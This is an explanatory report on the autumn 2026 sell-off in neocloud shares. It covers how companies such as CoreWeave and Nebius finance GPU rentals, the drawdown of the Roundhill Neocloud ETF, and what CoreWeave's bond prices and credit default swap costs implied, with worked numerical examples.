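# The collapse of neocloud stocks in the autumn of 2026

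## What neoclouds are and how their shares fell

Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, are companies whose main business is renting out computing power from AI chips. The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), the type used to train and run most AI models, and neoclouds buy them largely with borrowed money. Hyperscalers, the largest general cloud and internet companies, such as Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon, also rent out computing power. They compete with neoclouds for customers and also rent from them, so a change in a hyperscaler's plans can hurt a neocloud by increasing competition or by reducing demand.

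In October and November 2026 neocloud shares fell much further than the wider market. CoreWeave and Nebius each lost about half their value in the month to 6 November. On 30 November the fund manager Larry Berman wrote that the only exchange-traded fund (ETF) tracking the group was down about 50 percent. An ETF holds a basket of securities and trades like a single share.

The fall was part of a broader correction in AI-related shares, which makes its causes hard to separate. A neocloud's shares could fall because lenders wanted higher interest rates, customers might want less computing, a data center was running late, or investors were selling anything connected with AI.

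### How the business works

*AI Cloud Crash Puts CoreWeave and Nebius on Sale* (Thoelcke, 2026) lists AI labs, software companies, trading firms and other enterprises among the customers that rent capacity from neoclouds. Some rent for short periods and others sign contracts for several years. A neocloud's revenue backlog is the revenue it expects from signed contracts but has not yet earned. The neocloud collects this money only once the machines are running, though some customers make a prepayment, paying part of it before the capacity exists.

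Next the company raises money. It can sell new shares, which makes each existing share a smaller part of the business, or it can borrow. Contract-backed debt gives lenders a claim on particular chips and on the customer contracts that pay for them. Parent-level unsecured debt is borrowed by the main company with no chips or contracts pledged against it, so if the company fails, these lenders share whatever is left after claims on pledged assets. Suppliers can also provide money. In circular financing, a chipmaker funds a neocloud that spends the money on the chipmaker's own products.

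Much of the borrowing is in bonds, which investors trade among themselves after the company has sold them. A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer earns at the current price if the company pays in full. A bond that will pay $108 in a year yields 8 percent at a price of $100 and 20 percent at $90. When the price drops, the company pays nothing extra on that bond, but it will have to offer close to the new yield the next time it borrows. Traders measure changes in yield in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. They also watch the price of credit default swaps (CDS), contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. A higher price means traders think the debt is riskier.

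The neocloud then spends on chips, buildings and other long-lived assets, which is called capital expenditure. The GPUs need a building with enough electricity and cooling, so a neocloud that has its chips but not its power connection owes interest on equipment that earns nothing. Thoelcke points out that the neocloud collects rent last, well after it borrows.

Daniel Roberts, co-chief executive of IREN, said on a call on 5 November that investors used to ask how big a contract was and now asked "whether it can be delivered, financed and run at a profit" (quoted in Moadel, 2026, *IREN Sinks 15%, CoreWeave Tumbles 14% as Neocloud Stocks Backtrack Monday's Rally*).

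### A worked example

An invented project shows why those questions matter. A neocloud signs a customer who will pay $400 million a year for four years. It borrows $1,000 million at 8 percent interest and spends all of it at once on chips and a building. Construction takes a year. After that, the project costs $50 million a year to run, which leaves $350 million for the lenders at the end of each year. For simplicity, the chips are worth nothing when the contract ends.

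By the time the data center opens, the debt has grown to $1,080 million. A year later, interest has raised it to $1,166 million, and the first payment reduces it to $816 million. Three more payments clear the debt and leave $108 million for the shareholders, which is small compared with the $1,600 million the customer pays. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Case | Left for shareholders after four years of operation, or at the contract's original end date |
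|---|---|
| As planned | $108 million |
| Interest at 11 percent instead of 8 | shortfall of $37 million |
| Opening a year late, customer still pays for four years | shortfall of $10 million |
| Opening a year late, contract ends on its original date | shortfall of $333 million |
| Rent 10 percent lower | shortfall of $72 million |
| Customer prepays the first year's rent on signing | $192 million |

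A 300-basis-point increase in the interest rate eliminates the surplus, as does a year's delay, even if the customer is willing to wait. The signed backlog is still $1,600 million in both cases, so shareholders can learn less from a large backlog than it seems. Prepayment helps because the company borrows $400 million less at the start and therefore pays less interest.

The example also shows why a share price can halve when no one expects revenue to halve. Shareholders own what is left after lenders are paid. When little is left, a modest change in costs or rents changes the shares' value by a large proportion.

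Real companies have some protection that the invented company lacks. A fixed-rate loan keeps interest costs steady on a project already under way, so higher rates mainly affect the next project and any old debt the company must replace. A multi-year contract can fix the rent until it expires. Used GPUs also have some value, but it depends on rental prices and so would tend to fall just when the company needed the money. A company that is growing quickly has the least protection because it has to keep borrowing.

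Portfolio manager Dan Niles discussed the sell-off in BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia rally gives tech portfolio manager a chance to sell* (2026). He thought the US Federal Reserve was the bigger near-term risk, because higher interest rates make the AI buildout more expensive to finance. He also saw specialized cloud providers as vulnerable if big technology companies brought more computing in-house, which could lower the rent in the example.

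### From the June high to early December

AI shares peaked twice in 2026. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks chip stocks, set its record close of 14,634.72 on 22 June (Ehsan, 2026, *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%*). The Nasdaq-100, which includes many of the largest nonfinancial companies, reached its summer high on 2 June and then fell 11 percent by 29 July. A rally through August and September took it to a new record close of 31,224.47 on 6 October (MarketWatch, 2026, *Nasdaq-100 tumbles into its third correction this year as AI worries mount*). Neoclouds were already volatile during that rally. Nebius fell 14 percent during trading on 19 August (Bleeker, 2026, *Nebius Dives 14% and CoreWeave Falls 4% Before Rebounding*).

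Chip stocks never regained their June level. On 6 October their index closed at 13,217.82, 9.7 percent below its record. Berman therefore reasonably dates the AI sector's high to June, but 6 October is a more useful starting point for the neoclouds' autumn decline.

The slide began with the companies that had borrowed most heavily to build. On 8 October CoreWeave fell 7 percent, Nebius 6 percent and the software and cloud company Oracle 5 percent, while other cloud software shares barely moved. *CoreWeave Sinks 7% as Financed AI Buildout Names Sell Off* (Moadel, 2026) attributes the difference to how the builders had paid for their expansion. On 15 October CoreWeave fell again as investors sold its bonds, after its shares had dropped 15 percent, according to a headline published alongside 24/7 Wall St.'s *Philadelphia Semiconductor Index drops 3.6% to its lowest level* (2026). By the next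 day chip stocks had fallen for eight sessions in a row and lost 15.7 percent, as calculated in EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Index Rises 1.6%, Still 14.4% Below Oct. 6 Close* (2026).

On 26 October CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN each fell more than 4 percent before the market opened, after Elon Musk wrote that debt markets had nearly stopped funding companies that lacked substantial revenue outside AI data centers (EconoTimes, *Nebius, CoreWeave and Iren Fall More Than 4% in Premarket Trade*, 2026). On 30 October CoreWeave dropped 11 percent and Nebius 9 percent during trading on signals about spending from Microsoft and Alphabet (Moadel, *CoreWeave Sinks 11%, Nebius Tumbles 9%*, 2026). On 2 November the Nasdaq-100 closed more than 10 percent below its record.

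US voters voted in the midterm elections the following day. On 5 November chip stocks fell 12.25 percent, and neocloud stocks fell too, as investors feared that new state governments would slow data center construction. The Nasdaq Composite, a broader index than the Nasdaq-100, fell 5.52 percent that day, its biggest drop in 19 months according to Radar Digital's *Nasdaq falls 5.52% and enters correction amid AI stock selloff* (2026).

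About two thirds of the dollar fall in CoreWeave's share price between 6 October and 6 November came before the Microsoft and Alphabet news of 30 October and before the elections, in weeks when the news about neoclouds was mostly about financing. Thoelcke gives the price on 6 November as $45.89, down 49.9 percent from 6 October and 24.5 percent from 29 October, which implies prices near $92 and $61 on those dates. The timing does not prove what caused the fall, since chip stocks in general also fell heavily in those weeks, but it makes it hard to blame the elections for most of it.

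The wider market's worst week came later. On 20 November the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, fell 3.7 percent, its seventh daily loss in a row (Inquisitr, *S&P 500 and Dow enter correction as AI stocks sell off*, 2026). The Philadelphia index lost 10.73 percent that day and 17.1 percent over the week, its worst week since 2001 according to Faisal's *Nasdaq 100 Briefly Slips Into a Bear Market* (2026).

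On 23 November, neocloud shares and CoreWeave's bonds rose, the shares sharply, after the chipmaker Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as its chief executive. By midday on 24 November, IREN was down 15 percent, CoreWeave 14 percent and Nebius 13 percent. *Chip Stocks Just Pulled a Whipsaw* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that chip stocks had only two other sessions like that reversal in three decades.

The S&P 500 fell as much as 3.2 percent during trading on 25 November but closed only 0.3 percent lower, according to Associated Press figures in ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 11/25/2026* (2026). On 27 November the index gained 1.61 percent as investors bought AI shares that had fallen sharply, though it was still heading for its worst November since 2008, according to Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026).

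The recovery was fragile. On 4 December, CoreWeave was down 12 percent with an hour of trading left, after a newspaper reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was falling behind its revenue targets (Associated Press, *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain*, 2026).

Treasury yields fell on the worst of these days as investors bought government bonds for safety, so rising government borrowing costs do not explain the losses. On 20 November, CoreWeave lost 12 percent while the 10-year US Treasury yield fell 14 basis points to 4.91 percent, according to the Korean market report *뉴욕증시, 나스닥 5.3% 폭락...기술주 매도세 극심* (이, 2026). The yield fell again on 4 December, from 5.08 to 5.02 percent, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026).

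A neocloud, however, pays the Treasury yield plus a premium for the risk that it will default, and that premium can rise while Treasury yields fall. Rates were already high, and futures prices implied a roughly 95 percent chance that the Fed would raise its rate by a quarter point on 9 December. The general level of rates may well have weakened neocloud shares over the autumn, but the selling on those two days must have had another cause, most likely doubts about AI revenue or about the borrowers.

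### How far each index fell

Investors measure such falls by the drawdown, the percentage drop from an earlier high to a later price. A drawdown of 10 percent is usually called a correction, and one of 20 percent a bear market. Most reports apply these labels to closing prices, which affected how the falls in November 2026 were labeled.

| | Starting level | Later level | Drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|
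| S&P 500 | its recent high | 6,910.39 (20 November) | more than 10% |
| Nasdaq-100 | 31,224.47 (6 October) | 27,065.43 (30 November) | 13.3% |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | 14,634.72 (22 June) | 9,362.48 (4 December) | 36.0% |
| The same index from its October level | 13,217.82 (6 October) | 9,362.48 (4 December) | 29.2% |
| CoreWeave | about $92 (6 October) | $45.89 (6 November) | 49.9% |
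| Nebius | about $250 (6 October) | $130.78 (6 November) | 47.7% |

The S&P 500 was only 4 percent below its peak on 2 November, according to Econbrowser's *Nasdaq Correction* (2026). It and the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, were the last to enter a correction, both at the close on 20 November. By 4 December the S&P 500 had recovered to 7,297.07, 5.6 percent above its 20 November close.

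The Nasdaq-100 entered its third correction of the year on 2 November, with a drawdown of 10.4 percent, after earlier corrections in March and July. On 20 November it fell more than 20 percent below its record during trading but closed just short of that mark (Lange 2026, *Charlie Bilello Flags the Nasdaq 100's First Bear Market Since April 2025*). By closing prices, it narrowly missed a bear market.

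After the rally of 23 November and the reversal on 24 November, the index stood near 26,200, about 16 percent below the record close that MarketWatch gives. Both figures are estimates, worked back from the level and percentage change that 24/7 Wall St. displayed with Ehsan's article the next morning. They are consistent with the 30 November close of 27,065.43, a firmer figure that EconoTimes' *Nasdaq-100 Ends November Down More Than 4%, About 13% Below October Peak* (2026) took from Nasdaq's own data.

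Chip stocks were in a bear market. On 16 October, before the elections and the worst days of November, their index closed 24 percent below its June record. It fell more than 10 percent in both October and November, the first time since 2008 that it had fallen that much in two consecutive months, according to *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (Ehsan, 2026).

Even so, the neoclouds fell further than chip stocks. CoreWeave and Nebius lost about half their value between 6 October and 6 November, while chip stocks lost 23 percent between 6 October and 13 November.

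How much shareholders lost over the year also depended on how the shares had done before the autumn. The Philadelphia index was still up 35.9 percent on the year on 2 December, according to EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index Retains 35.9% 2026 Gain After Dec. 2 Drop* (2026), so the autumn fall erased only part of a very large gain. CoreWeave was down 42 percent on the year by midday on 24 November. It had been falling for some time, and on 6 October its price was already about a third below its 52-week high of $138.25. Nebius roughly tripled between January and 6 October, then lost about two thirds of its value in seven weeks. That erased nearly all of its gain and left it up 2 percent on the year at midday on 24 November.

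### The move into consumer staples

Some of the money that left AI shares stayed in the stock market. Investors often seek safety in consumer staples, companies that sell food, drink and household goods, because people keep buying these products when the economy weakens. On 13 November, consumer staples led the S&P 500's sectors with a gain of 1.39 percent, while technology came last with a loss of 1.7 percent, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed* (2026). The index fell 0.4 percent.

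Days like that were common early in the sell-off. Ryan Detrick, a strategist at the investment firm Carson Group, told MarketWatch on 2 November that most of the S&P 500's 11 sectors had risen that day while technology pulled the index down, and that October had followed a similar pattern. This can happen because the index weights companies by market value, so a few very large technology companies can outweigh hundreds of smaller ones. On 4 December the S&P 500 was down about 1.5 percent although more of its shares were rising than falling, the Associated Press reported. The grocer Kroger rose 3.2 percent, but it had just raised its profit forecast, so its gain is weak evidence that investors were moving to safer investments.

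EconoTimes described a shift toward defensive shares in November but did not say how much money moved, and a sector's gain on a single day does not measure the amount. The shift also failed to protect investors in the worst week. Up to the middle of November investors had mostly been selling AI shares, but in the five sessions to 20 November they sold almost everything. The S&P 500 lost 8.6 percent over those sessions and the Dow, which depends less on technology, lost 8 percent.

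## The Roundhill Neocloud ETF and the 50 percent figure

Berman (2026), in *AI correction not likely over until there is no cloud*, wrote that the one ETF for neoclouds was down "about 50 per cent in the past few months", arguably from extreme valuations. His chart shows the Roundhill Neocloud ETF (Nasdaq: NCLD). The fund began trading on 6 August 2026, and Terzo (2026), in *CoreWeave & Nebius Are Soaring*, called it brand new on 12 August. It was less than four months old when Berman wrote, so "the past few months" covers nearly all of its trading history.

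Roundhill Investments, a US fund company, filed its plans for the fund on 22 May, according to Value the Markets' *Roundhill Investments Launches Neocloud ETF Targeting AI Infrastructure Companies* (2026). Chip stocks set their record a month later, and the fund opened more than six weeks after that. Its price history therefore leaves out the first part of the AI correction, when neocloud shares were already falling steeply.

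Two older funds give an idea of how steeply the shares fell. One, listed by Pensions & Investments, aims for twice CoreWeave's daily move and lost 64 percent in the month to 17 July. A similar fund for Nebius, covered in Pensions & Investments' *NEBX*, lost 62 percent in the month to 16 July. A fund that doubles every daily move can do no better over a month than the share's own monthly return applied twice. Two falls of 40 percent in a row leave 36 percent of the money, so CoreWeave itself fell by at most 40 percent that month, and Nebius by at most 38 percent. The actual falls were probably a little smaller.

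### What the fund holds

Berman's word "tracks" is imprecise, because a manager picks the holdings and the fund follows no index. According to Roundhill Investments' *NCLD Neocloud ETF* (2026), the fund charges 0.65 percent a year, and the manager will generally trade only to rebalance once a quarter. A business counts as a neocloud company if at least half of its revenue, contracted backlog or committed capital expenditure is tied to neocloud work, which includes renting out GPUs, running AI data centers, and supplying their power, cooling and networking. Under Roundhill Investments' *NCLD prospectus*, the fund normally keeps at least 80 percent of its net assets in such companies.

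A company has to meet only one of the three measures, so a bitcoin miner with almost no AI revenue can qualify on its building plans. The fund therefore also includes companies whose main business today is not renting out computing power, and the price of bitcoin may affect some of its smaller holdings.

Most of the money, however, is in two companies. Roundhill Investments' *Supplement to the Fund’s Prospectus Dated August 5, 2026* (2026) describes a form of market-value weighting that favors the largest companies. At launch this put 30.83 percent of the fund in Nebius and 27.30 percent in CoreWeave (Roundhill Investments, 2026). The next largest holdings were IREN (7.72 percent), Hut 8 (6.32 percent), TeraWulf (4.97 percent) and Applied Digital (4.83 percent). The ten largest holdings made up 96 percent of the fund.

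Roundhill Investments' launch factsheet, *NCLD Roundhill Neocloud ETF* (2026), lists 16 holdings. A common measure of concentration is one divided by the sum of the squared weights. For this fund the result is about five, so it is about as concentrated as a fund with five equal holdings.

Such large positions could make the fund liable for corporate tax, which US funds can avoid only if they spread their assets and hold no more than a quarter of the total in any single company. Roundhill gets around this limit with total return swaps, contracts in which a bank pays the fund any gain on a share and the fund pays the bank any loss, plus a financing charge. The fund gets the share's return without owning the share, and it keeps Treasury bills to back the contracts. By mid-November Treasury bills equaled 56 percent of its assets, but the swaps still left it fully exposed to Nebius and CoreWeave.

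### Rebuilding the 50 percent figure

The fund started with 40,000 shares at $25 each, or $1 million. On 12 August Nebius rose 30.5 percent and CoreWeave 19.4 percent after reporting earnings. At the launch weights, those two moves alone would have lifted the fund by about 15 percent. Robinhood's *Roundhill Neocloud ETF* (2026) shows that the fund had reached its high of $28.10 by mid-August, little more than a week after it opened.

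Terzo's figures give some support to Berman's remark about valuations. After the jump, investors were paying 53 times annual revenue for Nebius and about 8 times for CoreWeave.

By early September the price had fallen to $21.80. It recovered with the rest of the AI sector and closed at $24.36 on 6 October, the day of the Nasdaq-100's record. YCharts' *Roundhill Neocloud ETF (NCLD)* (2026) gives the daily prices for the slide that followed. The fund lost 12 percent on 14 October and another 11 percent on 16 October, when it closed at $16.55. That was a 32 percent loss in eight sessions, about twice the loss in chip stocks over the same days. The price rose to $17.85 on 28 October but had fallen to $12.20 by the afternoon of 5 November, half its 6 October close.

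The fund had therefore already halved more than three weeks before Berman's column. It rose 14 percent on 11 November, to $15.95, then fell to a low of $9.54 in the second half of the month. Trackinsight's *Roundhill Neocloud ETF* (2026) puts the price at $12.88 on 1 December and $13.07 on 2 December, two trading days after the column. The table shows the loss from several starting points.

| Starting price | Fall to $13.07 (2 December) | Fall to the $9.54 low | Gain needed from $13.07 to recover |
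|---|---|---|---|
| $28.10, the August high | 53.5% | 66.0% | 115% |
| $25.00, the value per share at launch | 47.7% | 61.8% | 91% |
| About $22.34, the starting price implied by Trackinsight's return | 41.5% | 57.3% | 71% |
| $21.80, early September | 40.0% | 56.2% | 67% |
| $24.36, the close on 6 October | 46.3% | 60.8% | 86% |

Trackinsight reports a loss of 41.5 percent since 6 August, compared with 47.7 percent measured from $25. This is probably because Trackinsight starts from the first day's closing price and the fund lost about a tenth of its value that day.

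A 50 percent loss would put the price at $14.05 if measured from the August high, $12.50 from the launch value, or $12.18 from the price on 6 October. The closing prices on 1 and 2 December fell within that range, so "about 50 per cent" was a fair description. At its low, the price had been two thirds below the August high, but by 2 December it had risen 37 percent from that low.

The gain needed to recover, shown in the table's last column, is larger than the loss in every row because it is measured from a smaller amount. A $100 investment that loses 50 percent is worth $50, which has to double to reach $100 again. A loss of a fraction *d* needs a gain of *d*/(1 − *d*). The required gain rises quickly as losses deepen. At the $9.54 low, anyone who had bought at the high needed a gain of 195 percent to break even.

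### How much came from Nebius and CoreWeave

A holding's contribution to the fund's loss is roughly its weight multiplied by the fall in its share price. Investing.com's *Roundhill Neocloud ETF (NCLD)* (2026) gives weights and share prices for 3 September, and Investing.com also gives prices for mid-November. Between those dates the fund fell from $21.80 to $13.61, or 37.6 percent.

| Holding | Weight on 3 September | Its own fall | Contribution, in percentage points |
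|---|---|---|---|
| Nebius | 30.5% | 43.2% | 13.2 |
| CoreWeave | 26.4% | 34.4% | 9.1 |
| IREN | 8.2% | 54.1% | 4.4 |
| Hut 8 | 5.4% | 28.6% | 1.6 |
| Everything else | 29.4% | about 32% | 9.3 |
| Whole fund | 100% | 37.6% | 37.6 |

The row for everything else is what remains after subtracting the four named companies, so it also includes the effects of the fee and any changes the manager made to the weights.

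Nebius and CoreWeave account for 22 of the 38 points, or 59 percent of the decline, which is close to their 57 percent share of the fund at the start. The rest of the fund fell about 36 percent, against 39 percent for these two, so investors would have lost almost as much if Roundhill had left both companies out.

The much steeper October slide shows a similar split. At the September weights, the falls in Nebius and CoreWeave between 6 October and 6 November would have taken about 28 percentage points off the fund, which had lost 50 percent by the afternoon of 5 November.

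Companies with different customers and different debts all lost more than a quarter of their value, so something was pushing down the whole group. The common cause could be higher borrowing costs, weaker demand for computing or a broad sell-off of AI shares. Trouble at one company, such as a late data center, can explain only differences within the group, such as why IREN fell further than Hut 8.

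### What a narrow fund can show

Comparing the fund with a broader one helps a little with that question. On 13 October the Fidelity Cloud Computing ETF was at $45.44, according to Google's *Fidelity Cloud Computing ETF*, less than 2 percent below its high for the year. The neocloud fund closed that day at $20.60, already 27 percent below its August high. At that stage investors were selling the companies that build and rent out AI data centers but holding on to cloud stocks in general.

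This fits the view that concern about debt drove the October selling, since neoclouds depend on borrowing much more than large software companies do. But it doesn't rule out a fall in the price of computing as the cause, because software companies buy computing power and would gain from the lower rents that hurt neoclouds.

The fund is also a limited guide to the industry because it holds only publicly traded companies and weights them by market value, so the most highly valued companies affect it most. Share prices also don't show whether a company's machines are busy or whether it can pay its lenders, since shareholders can lose half their money while every bondholder still gets paid.

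The fund is also too small to have caused much of the selling reflected in its price. In mid-November its exposure to CoreWeave was worth about $26 million. CoreWeave's market value was $58.8 billion in August, and even after the autumn fall, the fund's stake was well under 0.1 percent of the company.

Berman's claim that only one ETF covers the sector matches Roundhill's description of its fund as the first of its kind. The claim is true of funds devoted to neoclouds as a group, but investors could also buy neoclouds inside broader funds, such as the Themes Cloud Computing ETF. *Themes Cloud Computing ETF Could Quietly Become One Of 2026’s Best Investments* (Smith, 2026) lists CoreWeave and Nebius among that fund's holdings, but its largest position was Alphabet at 6.2 percent and it had only $1.3 million in assets. The leveraged funds for single companies were more popular. The one for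 Nebius held $128 million in July, more than the Roundhill fund held in mid-November.

### The boom in narrow AI funds

Roundhill had good commercial reasons to sell funds that each covered a small part of the AI industry. In April 2026 it opened a fund that invests in makers of memory chips, and by August it was describing the fund as the fastest ETF ever to reach $25 billion in assets. On 26 June, four days after chip stocks set their record, Roundhill Investments (2026) announced that the company as a whole had passed $30 billion. It launched the neocloud fund on the same day as a fund for companies that make lasers and optical parts for data centers. Dave Mazza, its chief executive, said investors wanted "precise exposure to the AI infrastructure trade, not another broad tech fund".

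Other companies had the same idea. *קדחת קרנות הסל והבריחה מהמניות* (גרינולד, 2026), published in the Israeli business newspaper Globes on 25 October, reported that 2026 was heading for a record number of new funds devoted to parts of the AI industry. Bank of America's clients had withdrawn a record $14.8 billion from individual shares in one week while putting almost $19 billion into technology ETFs. Investment managers told Globes they found it hard to know whether prices would keep rising or they were buying at the top.

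Fund companies tend to launch such products when investors are keen on the theme, often after prices have risen a long way, which makes a large early loss more likely. The memory fund had a far more successful start than the neocloud fund. Yet by 8 October, before the worst of the autumn, it traded at $56.93, 30 percent below its high of $81.60, according to Google's *Roundhill Memory ETF*.

Investors kept putting money into the neocloud fund as its price fell. An ETF issues shares when investors put money in and cancels shares when they take it out, so changes in the share count show the direction of the flow. Stock Analysis' *Roundhill Neocloud ETF (NCLD)* (2026) lists 2.54 million shares on 27 August, when the fund had $55 million in assets. Investing.com's mid-November weights and share counts imply assets of about $96 million and roughly 6.6 million shares. Even at the lowest price up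 to that point, $11.49, the added shares would have brought in about $47 million.

Few investors seem to have left the fund after the crash of 20 November. Trackinsight lists its assets at €79 million on 2 December. If a euro was worth at least $1.10, the fund had at least as many shares outstanding then as in mid-November.

The fund also traded heavily, at about 1.2 million shares a day over the three months to mid-November, so many buyers probably held it only briefly. More than 60 percent of the shares outstanding in mid-November were created after 27 August, when the price was already well below its high. Most of the money in the fund had therefore lost less than the 53.5 percent fall from the August peak.

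## CoreWeave's bonds and the October sell-off

CoreWeave's shares lost more than a quarter of their value in the week of 12 to 16 October 2026. Its bonds fell too, and their prices help show how much of the damage came from debt. The news that week concerned two bonds, both unsecured debt of the parent company. In April 2026 CoreWeave sold $2.75 billion of bonds that pay 9.75 percent a year and mature in October 2031. In June it sold another $1.25 billion that pay 9.625 percent and mature in July 2032.

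The three main rating agencies, S&P, Moody's and Fitch, all rate CoreWeave below investment grade, or junk, according to 金融界's *认购订单超100亿美元！CoreWeave(CRWV.US)完成43.5亿美元贷款，凭Meta合同与AI芯片担保获投资级定价* (2026). S&P's rating is in the B category, according to MarketWatch's *CoreWeave's AI bonds tumble, raising red flags for the wider market* (2026). The B category is a step above CCC, which is for borrowers in serious danger of default.

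### The week of 12 October

KSL's *CoreWeave shares, bonds headed for steep weekly losses* reported that the 2031 bond was on course for its fifth weekly fall in a row, so its decline had begun in September, when the Federal Reserve raised its rate for the first time since 2023. On Monday 12 October, insuring CoreWeave's debt against default for five years cost almost 881 basis points a year, or about $88,000 a year for every $1 million of debt. The cost had been about 547 basis points at the end of June.

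On Tuesday investors sold the bonds, a day before the inflation figures came out.

On Wednesday morning the US government reported higher consumer price inflation for September than investors had expected, and the 10-year Treasury yield briefly jumped above 5.30 percent. CoreWeave's 2031 bond traded at 81 cents on the dollar, a yield of more than 15 percent, and the company's shares fell 15.5 percent, their worst day since February. Phillips and Peck (2026), in *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market*, thought the immediate cause of the sell-off was hard to pin down, though rising interest rates may have contributed. Treasury yields reversed the morning's rise by the end of the day, apparently because investors worried about AI bought government bonds for safety.

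On Thursday, CoreWeave's shares fell 6 percent before the market opened, and the 2031 bond's yield passed 16 percent, to which Elon Musk responded "yikes" on social media, according to Reuters' *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026). The shares recovered to close 5.9 percent higher.

The cost of default insurance also reached a record above 1,000 basis points that week, though sources differ on the exact figure. *What CoreWeave's CDS spike means for AI debt* (Owen, 2026) cites a CNBC report of a peak above 1,140 and a latest price near 1,038. A Reuters report reposted in Slashdot's *CoreWeave's Debt Stress Tests Private Credit's AI Financing Boom* (2026) gave about 1,200. Gavan Nolan of S&P Global Market Intelligence told CNBC that 1,000 or more is generally a sign of distress.

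The shares fell again on Friday, bringing their loss for the week to more than 25 percent, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yield Briefly Tops 16% as Earnings Week Begins* (2026). They had been down a little over 15 percent at Thursday's close, so Friday's fall must have been roughly 12 percent.

The following Monday, Goldman Sachs upgraded CoreWeave's shares and the bonds rose briefly. They fell to new lows on Tuesday 20 October, after Elice, a South Korean neocloud, lost 32 percent in its stock market debut. A portfolio manager with a large holding of AI bonds said that small overseas events like this would not have meant much a few weeks earlier (Burns, 2026, *CoreWeave Debt Tumbles Anew as Korean Neocloud IPO Tanks*).

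### The order of repayment

CoreWeave had $35.6 billion of debt on 30 June, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026), and about $42.7 billion by early December, according to 金融界. Reuters put the total at about $50 billion in October. CNBC reported more than $51 billion of "debt and obligations", so the higher totals probably include commitments other than loans and bonds.

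How much a lender would lose if CoreWeave failed depends on what backs the loan. CoreWeave pays for much of its equipment with contract-backed delayed draw term loans, which a borrower takes in stages as it needs the money. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five*, describes one for $2.6 billion that CoreWeave arranged in August through a separate subsidiary. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *CoreWeave*, found that every such loan in CoreWeave's filings is secured on specific customer contracts, and that the lenders take their money first from the cash each deal brings in. The parent company gets what is left and has to pay its unsecured bondholders from that and its other income.

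A hypothetical company's failure shows how much this order matters. A subsidiary owes $800 million on a contract-backed loan, and its parent, which has no assets other than the subsidiary, owes $400 million to unsecured bondholders.

| Value of the chips and contracts | Secured lenders receive | Bondholders receive | Bondholders' recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 million | $800 million | $200 million | 50 cents on the dollar |
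| $900 million | $800 million | $100 million | 25 cents |
| $800 million | $800 million | nothing | 0 cents |

If the assets lose 20 percent of their value, the bondholders recover nothing, while the secured lenders' recovery is unchanged. Shareholders are paid after the bondholders and get nothing in any of these cases.

Bondholders may also have to share the parent company's assets with other creditors. Lenders with recourse can pursue the parent for any shortfall if their collateral doesn't cover what they are owed. At the end of June, $31.4 billion of CoreWeave's debt was recourse and $3.7 billion was nonrecourse. The recourse figure includes both unsecured bonds and loans that have collateral as well as a claim on the parent. In September CoreWeave also sold $4.2 billion of convertible notes, which investors can exchange for shares. Investors who don't convert will probably rank alongside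 the other bondholders.

Burns gives prices for several layers of the debt in the days after the sell-off. The benchmark in the table is a short-term interest rate that moves with the Fed's rate.

| Debt | Interest | Price per $100 owed, 20–22 October |
|---|---|---|
| $8.5 billion contract-backed loan due March 2032, rated investment grade | About 5.9% on one part, benchmark plus 2.25 points on the other | $98.50 to $99.50 |
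| $3.1 billion contract-backed loan due November 2031 | Benchmark plus 4.5 points | $99 to $99.50 |
| $2.6 billion contract-backed loan due September 2031 | Benchmark plus 5.5 points | $97.75 to $98.75 |
| $2.75 billion unsecured bond due October 2031 | 9.75% | $79.25 |
| $1.25 billion unsecured bond due July 2032 | 9.625% | $77.50 |

CoreWeave's unsecured bonds traded about 20 cents on the dollar below its contract-backed loans. Lenders seem to have worried mainly about whether enough money would reach the parent company. If they had expected customers to abandon their existing contracts, the loans should have fallen much further.

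The loan prices are weaker evidence about future demand, because a lender with the first claim can be repaid in full even if the business does badly, and a floating interest rate helps keep a loan's price steady when rates rise. The August loan also runs for about five years, while the customer contracts behind it last about three on average, so its last repayments may depend on renting the chips out again.

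Even during the contract, the value of the collateral depends on CoreWeave's ability to build. Cape Fear Advisors point out that customers have to pay only if CoreWeave delivers the computing power.

### What 75 cents on the dollar means

Berman quoted the 2032 bond at 75 cents on the dollar in his 30 November column. On the same day, 中财网's *CoreWeave借Meta芯片抵押获43亿低息贷款 避开垃圾评级高成本* (2026) put the price slightly below 75 cents and the yield at about 16.7 percent.

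For each $100 of face value, the bond pays $9.625 a year, in two installments, and returns the $100 in July 2032. A buyer on 30 November therefore expected about $54 of interest over the remaining 5.6 years, plus the $100, for an outlay of $75. The yield *y* is the discount rate that makes those future payments worth exactly what the buyer pays today:

price = sum of 4.8125 / (1 + *y*/2)^*k* + 100 / (1 + *y*/2)^*n*

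Here *k* is the number of half-years until each interest payment, and *n*, about 11.25, is the number of half-years until the bond matures. At a yield of 16.7 percent, the interest payments are worth about $34 today and the final $100 is worth about $41, for a total of $75.

Dividing $9.625 by $75 gives only 12.8 percent. The rest of the yield comes from the $25 gain at maturity, which the buyer gets only if CoreWeave repays in full.

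CoreWeave pays about $120 million a year in interest on this bond. If it had to refinance the full $1.25 billion at 16.7 percent, the interest would rise to about $209 million. David Royal, chief investment officer at the financial company Thrivent, told MarketWatch that many such companies borrow for fairly short periods but "you can't refinance it at 15%".

### What default insurance implied

Traders often turn the price of a credit default swap into a probability of default. Let *s* be the annual cost of insurance as a fraction of the debt, and *R* the fraction that lenders would recover after a default. A seller of insurance loses 1 − *R* if the borrower defaults. To break even, the seller needs an annual premium equal to that loss multiplied by the yearly default rate, so the implied default rate is *s*/(1 − *R*). If that rate stays constant, the probability of at least one default within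 five years is about:

1 − exp(−5*s*/(1 − *R*))

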